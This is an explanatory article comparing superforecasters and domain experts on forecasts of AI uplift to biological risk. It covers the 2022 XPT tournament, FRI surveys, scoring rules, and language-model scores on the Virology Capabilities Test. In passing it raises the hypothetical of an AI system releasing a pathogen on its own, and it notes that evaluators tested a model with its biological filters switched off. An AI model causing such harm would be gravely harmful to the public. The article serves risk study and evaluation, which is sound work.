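# Generalist forecasters and domain experts on AI uplift to biological risk

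## Who is being compared, and what are they asked to predict?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer hard questions about laboratory biology. This ability helps researchers, but it might also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. There is no known AI-assisted epidemic, so researchers can't estimate the risk from past cases and have collected forecasts instead. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run most of these surveys since 2022. It asks the same questions of superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on past questions about world events, and domain experts, who know biology, biosecurity or AI but often have no forecasting record.

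Two sets of these forecasts can now be compared with results. The first underestimated AI's progress on a virology test, while the second overestimated how many novices would succeed at laboratory tasks with LLMs. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a written test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but it had already happened. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked how many novices with LLMs would complete three core laboratory tasks in a 2025 randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The median forecast was 27%, and the result was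 5.2%.

### Superforecasters

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011. Five university-based groups competed to put accurate probabilities on geopolitical events, and the Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project put its 60 best performers from the first year, roughly the top 2%, in five elite teams of 12. In the second year these teams beat every other group by a wide margin, and their scores didn't slide back toward the average, as they should have if the first-year scores had been mostly luck.

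On questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters had an average error score of 0.25 in the first week, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone (this is the Brier score, explained below, where lower is better). Some of that gap came from teamwork. Ordinary teams scored about 0.4 in the same week, so working in a team helped a little even without selection, and the superforecasters had the best teammates. The tournament shows that people chosen this way forecast well in teams, but it doesn't show exactly how much of that accuracy remains when one of them fills in a survey alone.

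Questions about novices in a virology laboratory, or about an epidemic in 2028, are also very different from those in the forecasting record. The 199 questions of the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, and forecasters could revise their answers until the close. A typical one asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Recruitment still relies on similar questions. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Getting It Righter* describes how the company Good Judgment Inc. finds new superforecasters through an open website with questions on wars, inflation and elections.

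Some superforecasters have scientific backgrounds. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists pharmacy, biochemistry and computer science among the group's fields, along with law and photography. But the tournaments covered too many subjects for anyone to be an expert in all of them, and the paper calls superforecasters "super-generalists".

The same paper repeats the well-known claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by roughly 30%, which is wrong as stated. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, writing as officers of Good Judgment, say in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that nobody has the data for a direct comparison. The available data cover 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, on which Good Judgment's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence community's internal prediction market. That method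 pooled answers from superforecasters and ordinary forecasters and weighted them with an algorithm, so the figure reflects both the forecasters' skill and the effect of the algorithm.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 literature review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The study was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. The reviewers also suspected, with 40% confidence, that expertise helps more in technical fields such as machine learning than in politics. This evidence gave little reason to expect either group to clearly outperform the other on AI and biology.

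### Domain experts

"Domain expert" covers people who could not do each other's jobs. Biosecurity specialists study who might misuse biology and what obstacles they face, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Virologists and other wet-lab biologists know how experiments go wrong and how long it takes to learn to fix them. AI researchers know what current models can do and how fast that is changing.

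The biological surveys draw mostly on biological specialists. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists as separate groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that, of the 46 experts in the 2025 study with the virology test, 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab research, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in wet-lab biology only. None of these categories covers AI expertise. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, and 78% had a doctorate. AI specialists mostly appear in other surveys, such as the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes that panel as following AI scientists, industry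 leaders, economists and policy researchers alongside superforecasters.

Few people are well qualified for both kinds of panel, mostly because of the time it takes. Virology requires years at the bench, and much of what a virologist learns there is never written down. Knowledge of AI goes out of date within months. A virologist who found a chatbot useless a year ago may remember it accurately, but that product no longer leads the field. The questions require both kinds of knowledge. To predict the date of the virology result, a forecaster needs a virologist's sense of how hard the test is and an AI researcher's sense of how quickly models improve on such tests.

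Knowing a subject also doesn't guarantee forecasting it well. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes Tetlock's earlier work, in which political professionals forecasting up to five years ahead often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. One likely cause is that people learn little from forecasts whose answers arrive years later. Expertise did help in the COVID-19 pandemic. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, in which the experts were more accurate on all four questions. But the experts were also far too confident. Their median forecast of British deaths by the end of the year was 30,000, and the actual number was 75,346. Each expert gave ranges that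 were meant to contain the right answer 75% of the time, or for three of the four questions, but did so for only 1.8 on average. No superforecasters took part, so the study can't show whether they would have forecast better than the experts.

### From a test score to an epidemic

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than the same kind of person can do with the internet alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it more neutrally, as a change in human performance attributable to AI access, and objects that the word "uplift" presupposes an improvement. The objection is fair, because in the Active Site trial the group with LLMs did slightly worse on the main measure than the group without them (5.2% against 6.6%), though a gap that small could easily be chance.

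Worry about biological uplift depends on a series of steps. A model scores well on a test of virology knowledge. A novice who consults it can then do laboratory work that was out of reach before. Someone with that new ability decides to attempt an attack, and the attempt succeeds well enough to cause an epidemic. A strong result at one step does not guarantee the next.

For the early links, results differ between computer tasks and laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, though novices with and without access scored about the same on long-form virology questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the primary paper on the Active Site trial, tested novices in a laboratory and reports no comparable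 gain on the full set of core tasks. The later links include how many people want to cause an epidemic and how well a health service would contain one. Tests of a model don't measure either, and virologists have no special insight into how many people want to cause an epidemic.

The final event can also happen without the chain. Parry and colleagues count an outbreak as human-caused whether somebody released the pathogen deliberately or it escaped from a laboratory by accident. A forecaster's probability for such an outbreak therefore includes some risk that involves no attacker and perhaps no AI.

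### What can be scored

Surveys on this subject mix three kinds of question. The first is about capability milestones, such as the year in which AI matches a team of virologists on the VCT. The second is about the result of an uplift trial that has not yet been published. The third is about the probability of a rare disaster, usually a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Questions about milestones and trials can be answered within months or years. The disaster question is the one policymakers care about, but it may never produce a useful answer.

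The standard measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and reality, summed over both outcomes. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some model will pass a certain test this year. If a model passes, she scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. If none does, she scores (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28.

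The scoring rule is "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. Lower scores are better. If she believes 80% and reports it, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. If she reports either 100% or 60% instead, it rises to 0.40. In general, reporting p when she believes q adds 2(p − q)² to her expected score.

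The result of a trial is a quantity, so forecasters often give quantiles: a median, say, with a 25th and a 75th percentile around it. The forecaster thinks the truth has an even chance of landing between those outer two. One simple way to score such a range is to take its width and add a penalty for missing, which for a 50% range is four times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. Lower is again better. Imagine a trial in which 6% of novices succeed:

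| Forecaster's 25th to 75th percentile | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 2% to 50% | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 20% to 40% | 20 | 4 × 14 = 56 | 76 |

The middle forecaster's answer was correct but not useful, and the score reflects that. Fuller versions of the rule add the error of the median and use several ranges at once. Parry and colleagues used a scoring rule for quantile forecasts on 12 questions with known answers to identify their most accurate respondents.

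None of this helps much with rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, a tenfold difference that could matter a great deal to a government's budget. If no epidemic occurs that year, their Brier scores are 0.000002 and 0.0002, which are too close to show who had the better estimate. Even a hundred years without an epidemic, with the risk constant throughout, would favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) mixed short-run and long-run questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives one purpose of this design as finding out whether short-run accuracy is linked to particular long-run forecasts. This is a reasonable approach, but it doesn't prove that people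 who are right on the short-run questions are also right on the long-run ones.

### Conditional forecasts and medians

Many of the risk questions call for a conditional forecast, which is a probability given on the assumption that something else has happened. A baseline forecast is made without that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, uses certain test results "achieved in the first quarter of 2026" as the condition and an epidemic in 2028 as the event.

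Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of passing some test next year. Her conditional forecasts for the later risk of an epidemic are 1% if it passes and 0.2% if it doesn't. Her baseline forecast should then be 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.36%. This baseline already includes some allowance for AI, so it doesn't estimate the risk in a world without AI. If AI does pass the test, her forecast should rise to about 1%, unless she has learned something else in the meantime.

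The forecaster's increase from 0.36% to 1% may partly reflect harm from the ability the test measures. It also reflects her inference that, if AI passed, it would be advancing faster than she had thought in ways the test doesn't measure. Conditional forecasts also can't be scored if the condition never occurs. Parry and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking people how their risk estimates would change under various trial results, then telling them the real result three months later and asking again. Of the original 77 people, 65 answered the second time.

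Studies report the median answer, with half the group above it and half below, because a few high answers can raise the mean a lot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers whose estimates of existential risk from AI had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The effect is stronger with very small probabilities. If nine people say 0.1% and a tenth says 20%, the mean is about 2% and the median is still 0.1%.

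A median can hide the outlying forecast that would matter most if it were right, so the spread is worth checking whenever a study reports it. When Parry and colleagues first asked for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference.

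## How far apart were the groups on biological risk in 2022?

In 2022, the median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. The groups were much closer on smaller disasters, and the superforecasters gave the higher number for very deadly bioweapon attacks. The forecasts come from the XPT, which FRI ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of its 14 biology questions were about AI, so the answers show what each group believed before there was much evidence about uplift.

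### How the tournament worked

The organisers had to motivate people to forecast events they might not live to see. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the XPT used "reciprocal scoring", which Hadshar explains in a post with FRI on the tournament's AI forecasts. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer these predictions were, the higher the score. FRI also gave prizes for good written rationales, which gave participants a reason to share their best arguments.

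Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing how other participants will forecast, which doesn't necessarily make them better at predicting the future. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Within both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. That would be a reason to favour the lower estimates if reciprocal scores tracked long-run accuracy, but nobody knows yet whether they do.

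The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Each team wrote a wiki page giving its strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower numbers, and the main uncertainties. Experts and superforecasters argued with each other only later, and the main results are medians from the final stage.

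FRI kept the gravest pathogen questions out of this process. These covered catastrophe (the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years) and extinction (a world population below 5,000). FRI's funders were concerned about information hazards, which are pieces of true information that could help someone do harm. Specialists explaining in writing how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity might produce such information. FRI instead asked only for numerical forecasts, in one survey before the tournament and another after it. This was a sensible precaution, but it means there are no written reasons for the groups' largest disagreement about biology.

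### Who the biorisk experts were

Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk. Williams counts eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors, a professor and two people in advisory or strategic jobs in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, with some people in more than one role. Six worked on health security. The other eight came from technology policy, infectious disease forecasting, computational biology, synthetic biology and bioengineering. None had virology as their listed field. The group was more junior than the experts in FRI's 2025 study, most of whom had doctorates.

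The experts were probably also more worried than most people in their field. FRI recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that treats preventing extinction as a priority. When a reader asked about this, FRI replied that it would expect these experts to be more concerned than people at a global health security conference. About 42% of the tournament's experts across all subjects had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Biological knowledge alone therefore can't explain the gap between the groups. The experts could still be right, since some may have joined the movement because they had studied the risks and found them high.

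Only seven of the 14 experts completed the final survey, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters. With seven answers, each expert median for catastrophe or extinction is one person's forecast, and it could have moved noticeably up or down if one more expert had finished.

### The forecasts

The table gives each group's median. The last three rows are expected numbers of events, which can be fractions. For example, an outbreak would count as 0.3 events if a later panel thought there was a 30% chance that it had escaped from a laboratory.

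| Question | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen does the same | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen, by 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen, by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
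| Laboratory escapes killing over 1,000 people, by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Bioweapon attacks killing over 1,000 people, by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Bioweapon attacks killing over 100,000 people, by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |

For engineered pathogens, the gap grows with the size of the disaster. The experts' median is about 2.6 times the superforecasters' for an epidemic that kills over 1% of people, about four times for a catastrophe and 100 times for extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how often an engineered catastrophe would lead to extinction, though a ratio of two medians needn't match what any single person believes. The result is about one in 80 for the superforecasters and one in three for the experts. Most of the 100-fold gap therefore comes from disagreement over whether a pathogen that had already killed a tenth of humanity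 could kill nearly everyone else. Evidence on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory would do little to settle that.

The experts' median for a natural catastrophe, however, was slightly below the superforecasters'. Both groups thought biology was less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Even the experts' combined figure for extinction from any pathogen, 1.01%, was about a third of the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of 3.3% for a biological existential catastrophe by 2120. Ord's category is slightly broader than extinction.

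### The experts' zero

The last row of the table is odd. The experts gave more than twice the superforecasters' probability that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of people, or about 80 million. Yet their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing over 100,000 people was zero for both states and non-state actors. The superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by non-state actors.

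The different end dates explain some of this, since the attack question stops at 2050. But if the experts' 10.25% were spread evenly over the years to 2100, nearly 4% would fall before 2050. The 10.25% is consistent with zero only if almost all of the risk comes after 2050.

Williams offers two explanations. The experts may have had in mind a route to disaster that the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. The XPT defined a non-state actor as a person, a group of people or an organisation, so an AI might not count. Some teams in the tournament named bioweapons as a way for AI to cause extinction, but the idea doesn't appear in FRI's summary of the teams' arguments about biology. An accident with an engineered pathogen is a more ordinary route that the questions missed. But the experts expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than the superforecasters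 did, so this explanation works only if they thought the rare escape would be far worse.

The other explanation is that one or both groups didn't connect their overall estimates to their estimates for particular routes. This seems more likely for the experts, because people think about the two questions differently. A forecaster asked how many attacks will kill over 100,000 people looks at history and finds none, but thinks about where biotechnology is going when asked whether an engineered pathogen could kill 1% of humanity by 2100. People are also tempted to answer "How many?" with a whole number, although someone who sees a 10% chance of one attack should say 0.1. At least some experts did use fractions, since their median for state attacks killing over 1,000 people was 1.4.

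The mismatch could also come from the sample, even if every expert answered consistently. Eleven of the 14 biology questions were optional, and some drew only a few experts, so the 10.25% and the zero may come from different people. Either way, the zero is weak evidence that experts considered large attacks impossible, and the 10.25% is hard to use without knowing which routes it includes.

### What they argued about

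From the historical record, teams most often estimated a 0.3% to 0.35% yearly chance of a natural epidemic that kills over 1% of people, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' forecast was only 3.63%, which implies a yearly risk about a seventh of the historical one, and the experts' was 8.14%, or about a third of the historical yearly risk. The main reason for the lower forecasts was modern medicine, especially vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics in history struck people with no previous exposure to a disease, as when smallpox reached the Americas. In a connected world, a similar disaster would need a pathogen that is new to everyone. Teams also listed faster travel, changing land use and ageing populations as reasons for higher risk, often without saying how much weight each deserved.

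There are almost no recorded deliberate attacks, and the teams disagreed about which cases to count. Some wanted only confirmed, successful uses of a bioweapon. Others would have included suspected attempts, or cases where someone might have used a bioweapon if they could have got one. Most teams chose the strict definition, which made the base rate zero for most of the bioweapon questions. The exception was attacks by states that killed at least 1,000 people, because Japan used bioweapons in China during the Second World War. Both groups' forecasts for attacks of this size were above the historical rate.

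They went higher mainly because of technology. Most teams expected it to become easier to make or alter pathogens, so that more people could obtain a dangerous one, and several forecasters thought attack would stay easier than defence. Teams disagreed about how hard it is to make a pathogen that is both deadly and contagious enough, and about whether anyone who had one would manage to use it. The later uplift studies try to answer these same questions with tests and trials.

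The third argument was about motive. Many forecasters doubted that bioweapons are worth having, because they are hard to develop and can't be aimed. One wrote, "I'm struggling to see the incentive for a state to resort to biological weapons", given all the other ways to kill people. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want bioweapons as a deterrent, and that a group hoping to kill everyone wouldn't mind that they can't be aimed.

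The superforecasters expected states to carry out about four times as many attacks killing over 100,000 people as non-state actors, even though the argument from motive is strongest for states, which have their own territory and populations to protect. They seem to have given more weight to capability than to motive. Both groups also expected states to keep pursuing bioweapons. The experts predicted that observers would believe 10.5 countries had active bioweapons programmes by 2050, and the superforecasters predicted seven.

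### How little the debate changed

Both groups changed some of their estimates between the surveys before and after the tournament, but they did not move toward agreement. Both cut their estimates of extinction risk from natural pathogens by about a factor of ten. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters made a similar cut while the experts went up slightly, so the gap between them grew roughly tenfold. Estimates of catastrophe risk stayed within the same order of magnitude. Williams reports that the pattern holds among people who answered both surveys, so dropouts didn't cause it.

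These changes are weak evidence of how well argument persuades, because FRI had kept these questions out of the debate. Participants may have carried over lessons from related questions, or they may have just picked a different very small number the second time. The tournament as a whole provides better evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the incentives to share good arguments. Some participants later blamed fatigue. The two groups had been forecasting for months before they met, and nobody was required to post in the forum.

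Early results don't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk, so relying on the best short-run forecasters wouldn't favor either the high or the low estimates.

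Williams suggested asking more questions that could be answered sooner, such as how fast AI improves at understanding biology, and asking how different policies would change the risk, and FRI's 2025 study did both.

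## When did forecasters expect AI to match expert virologists, and when did it?

Between December 2024 and February 2025, FRI asked 68 people when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Most said after 2030. According to FRI and SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 could do it by April 2025, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late. Some of that error may have come from misjudging how well the virologists would do rather than how fast AI would improve, because respondents had to estimate both.

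### The survey

The 68 respondents were 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. FRI recruited experts through laboratories, think tanks, workshops and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a network of engineering biology researchers. About 46% of the experts had studied a branch of biology and 26% medicine. Only the workshops, which were on AI and biosecurity, favoured people with some knowledge of AI.

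FRI mainly asked about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. It then described thirteen possible AI capabilities and asked how each would change that risk. Some were defined by results on written tests, such as the VCT or a set of long-form questions about creating a biological threat. FRI also asked people to imagine that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which depends on people's laboratory skills as well as on the information a model can provide.

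Respondents also said when they expected AI to reach these capabilities. The date for the VCT mattered because the median expert thought the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

### How the test works

SecureBio designed the VCT to measure virologists' unwritten knowledge. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists (not the 68 people in FRI's survey) wrote over 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The writers needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had nearly six years on average.

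Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. They cover methods useful for both beneficial and harmful work, but SecureBio excluded a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

In the usual format, a question comes with several statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for choosing every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A fairly small advantage on each statement can therefore double the final score. Suppose each question has seven statements and mistakes are independent. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get 21% of the questions right, while someone who is right about 89% of the statements will get 44%.

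Those two scores are close to the real ones. SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them questions from those areas only, which favored them. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the same questions. About three dozen people took part, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, so only about two of them did better than o3.

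The answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, so a score measures how often someone agrees with them. An expert could lose points for using an unusual method that works well in her own laboratory. SecureBio thinks models do well partly because their training data contain the views of many specialists, while each virologist knows mainly her own specialty. It also found a few questions on which several models consistently gave a different answer from the official one. Some of those official answers may be wrong, though SecureBio doesn't say how many.

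### The best of five teams

FRI set a higher bar than the average virologist by using a team's performance. A team can combine what its members know. It also has an advantage specific to this test, because experts settled the official answers by agreeing with each other, and a team that discusses a question uses a similar process.

Choosing the best of five teams raises the threshold further, partly through luck. If five equally good teams took the test and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest score would typically be about six points above the average.

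The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and SecureBio compared models with teams of virologists after the survey, because respondents had said that AI matching such teams would greatly raise the risk. FRI reports that o3 could match a group of top-performing virologists, but its summary doesn't give the teams' sizes or scores, or the questions they answered. The chart of forecasts also describes the milestone slightly differently from the main text, as AI outperforming the best team rather than matching it.

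Another figure is hard to reconcile with the result. In May 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. If the best team would get 55% on the whole test, o3 was more than ten points short in April 2025. Perhaps the teams answered only some of the questions, and o3 did better on those than on the rest. The newspaper's comparison may also be loose, since its range is above the best score in SecureBio's own results from the month before, which was 52%.

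If the newspaper is right, AI reached the milestone in spring 2026 instead of spring 2025, and a forecast of 2031 would still be more than four years too late.

The forecasters were asked about AI matching the best team of virologists, but press coverage has also confused this milestone with the easier one of outperforming individual virologists. When SecureBio announced in April 2025 that leading models could outperform individuals, TIME described this as the capability the forecasters had been asked about. AI passed the median individual virologist more than a year before the result with o3.

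### What each group expected

Most experts in the study by Williams and colleagues thought that the AI capabilities it asked about would generally arrive between 2030 and 2040. FRI says that neither experts nor superforecasters expected AI to match expert virologists until about 2030, but its summaries don't give separate dates for the two groups.

The combined median for the VCT mostly reflects the experts' forecasts, because experts made up two thirds of the panel. Even if all 22 superforecasters had answered 2026, the median would still have been after 2030 if 35 of the 46 experts had given dates after 2030. FRI's description suggests that the superforecasters' dates were also too late, but it doesn't show which group was closer, so this result can't show whether generalists or specialists forecast better.

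A median date also doesn't show how surprised a forecaster should be. Suppose that in January 2025 she gave AI an even chance of reaching the milestone by the start of 2031. If she thought it equally likely to happen in any given month, provided it hadn't happened already, she would have put the chance of its happening by the end of April 2025 at about 4%. That is a bad miss, but a forecaster who gives many 4% chances should expect some of those events to happen. If she expected progress to be slow at first and faster later, her estimate for April would have been even lower.

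FRI thinks AI had probably reached a second milestone, strong performance on the long-form questions about creating a biological threat. If FRI is right, AI had reached two of the thirteen capabilities within months of the survey.

### Had it already happened?

Part of the respondents' mistake was about what AI could already do. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, about ten months before the survey began, was the first model to outscore the median virologist SecureBio tested. The table gives scores for models released around the time of the survey, taken from SecureBio and from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results on the test.

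| Model | Released | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 31% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 27 February 2025 | 28% |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 43.8% |

The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did better than three quarters of the virologists. If the best team would have scored 35% or less on the whole test, o1 had matched it by about the time the survey opened, and respondents were predicting something that had already happened. If the team would have scored higher, no model matched it until a couple of months after the survey closed.

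Respondents couldn't look up the results, because SecureBio didn't publish them until April. TIME reports that they also didn't know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of FRI's study, was already testing models on the VCT. Telling them would have revealed much of the answer. It would also have made the survey a better test of how people think about AI progress, since everyone would have started from the same facts.

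Forecasters can be wrong about how good models are today or about how fast they're improving. Someone who believed that the models of January 2025 were far worse than a typical virologist could have forecast 2031 even with a sensible view of the pace of progress. In its heading for the result, FRI draws the more modest conclusion that experts are "underestimating current LLM capabilities". Showing people recent scores would correct that error, but it wouldn't help someone who had seen the scores and expected progress to stop.

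Even the public trend in early 2025 might not have helped forecasters much. The two models released in late February scored lower than o1 had in December, so a forecaster who knew all the scores up to then could reasonably have thought that progress on this test had stalled. Then o3 beat o1 by about nine points.

Many virologists had little experience with LLMs on which to base a forecast. After some of its participants finished the test, SecureBio asked them whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, and all of them said they didn't currently use LLMs in their work. These people weren't FRI's respondents, but FRI was recruiting from the same kinds of laboratories at about the same time.

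Lack of contact with AI can't be the whole explanation. SecureBio's staff work on both virology and AI and designed the test, yet they were surprised too. They had set out to learn whether models could match virologists and hadn't expected to find that models had begun to surpass them a year earlier.

Part of the surprise was that individual virologists were worse than SecureBio had expected at finding the answers that other experts agreed on. FRI's respondents may also have overestimated virologists, which would have made their forecast dates too late even if they were right about AI. For example, a forecaster could have predicted that the best model would score 44% in April 2025, almost exactly what o3 got. If she also thought that a top team of virologists would score 75%, she would have said that AI was years away from matching them.

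The question therefore combined two forecasts, one of a model's score and one of a team's score, so the answers can't show which was wrong. Asking forecasters to predict each score separately would have shown this. Overestimating virologists may have contributed as much to the error as underestimating AI, which is the usual explanation.

### One error or many?

The VCT result counts as roughly one error, rather than dozens, for judging how well people forecast AI and biology. The forecasters all answered the same question without access to the test results, and one event proved most of them wrong. If SecureBio had written a harder test, or if OpenAI had released o3 two years later, they would all have looked better.

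The other capabilities don't yet add much evidence. Most forecasts fall between 2030 and 2040, so events by 2026 can show that those forecasts were too late but not that they were too early. Every clear miss so far was therefore bound to be in the same direction, which alone doesn't show a general bias.

As a rough calculation, suppose each of the thirteen capabilities had a 4% chance of arriving within four months, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would arrive that early is 41%, so a single early arrival would be unremarkable. The chance of two or more is about 9%, so two early arrivals are some evidence that the forecast dates were too late in general. But this evidence is weaker than the 9% figure suggests, because the same models take all of these tests, and a model that is good at one is usually good at others.

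Models have also beaten or come close to experts on tests other than the VCT. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares models with experts on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Experts scored 38.4%, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6%. On ProtocolQA, a test of fixing protocols that have failed, experts scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1, 79% to 76.9%.

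Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds the same pattern across most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk. Models mostly scored below experts in early 2023, then quickly passed them, often coming close to a perfect score. FRI's respondents didn't forecast these results, so the results don't count as further forecasting errors. But they suggest that forecasters would have given an earlier date for the VCT if they had assumed models would take about as long to pass experts on it as on older tests.

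A virologist could reasonably have objected to using that method here because the VCT differed from the older tests. SecureBio had designed its questions so that web searches wouldn't answer them, and many depended on images and unwritten knowledge. The objection would have been partly right, since Epoch AI names the VCT as an exception to the generally near-perfect scores. The test was harder for models than its predecessors, but it was also very hard for virologists.

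### Scores since o3

Models have kept improving on the VCT, though no later release has gained as much over its predecessor as o3 did over o1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48% in November 2025, according to TakeOverBench. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. OpenAI's next flagship, released to a limited group in June 2026, scored about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. That is about ten points higher than o3's score 14 months earlier.

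In April 2025, a few virologists could still beat o3 on questions from their own fields. A year later, GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist SecureBio had tested, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done earlier. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, and the model didn't refuse any questions, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than the answers people can get from the public version.

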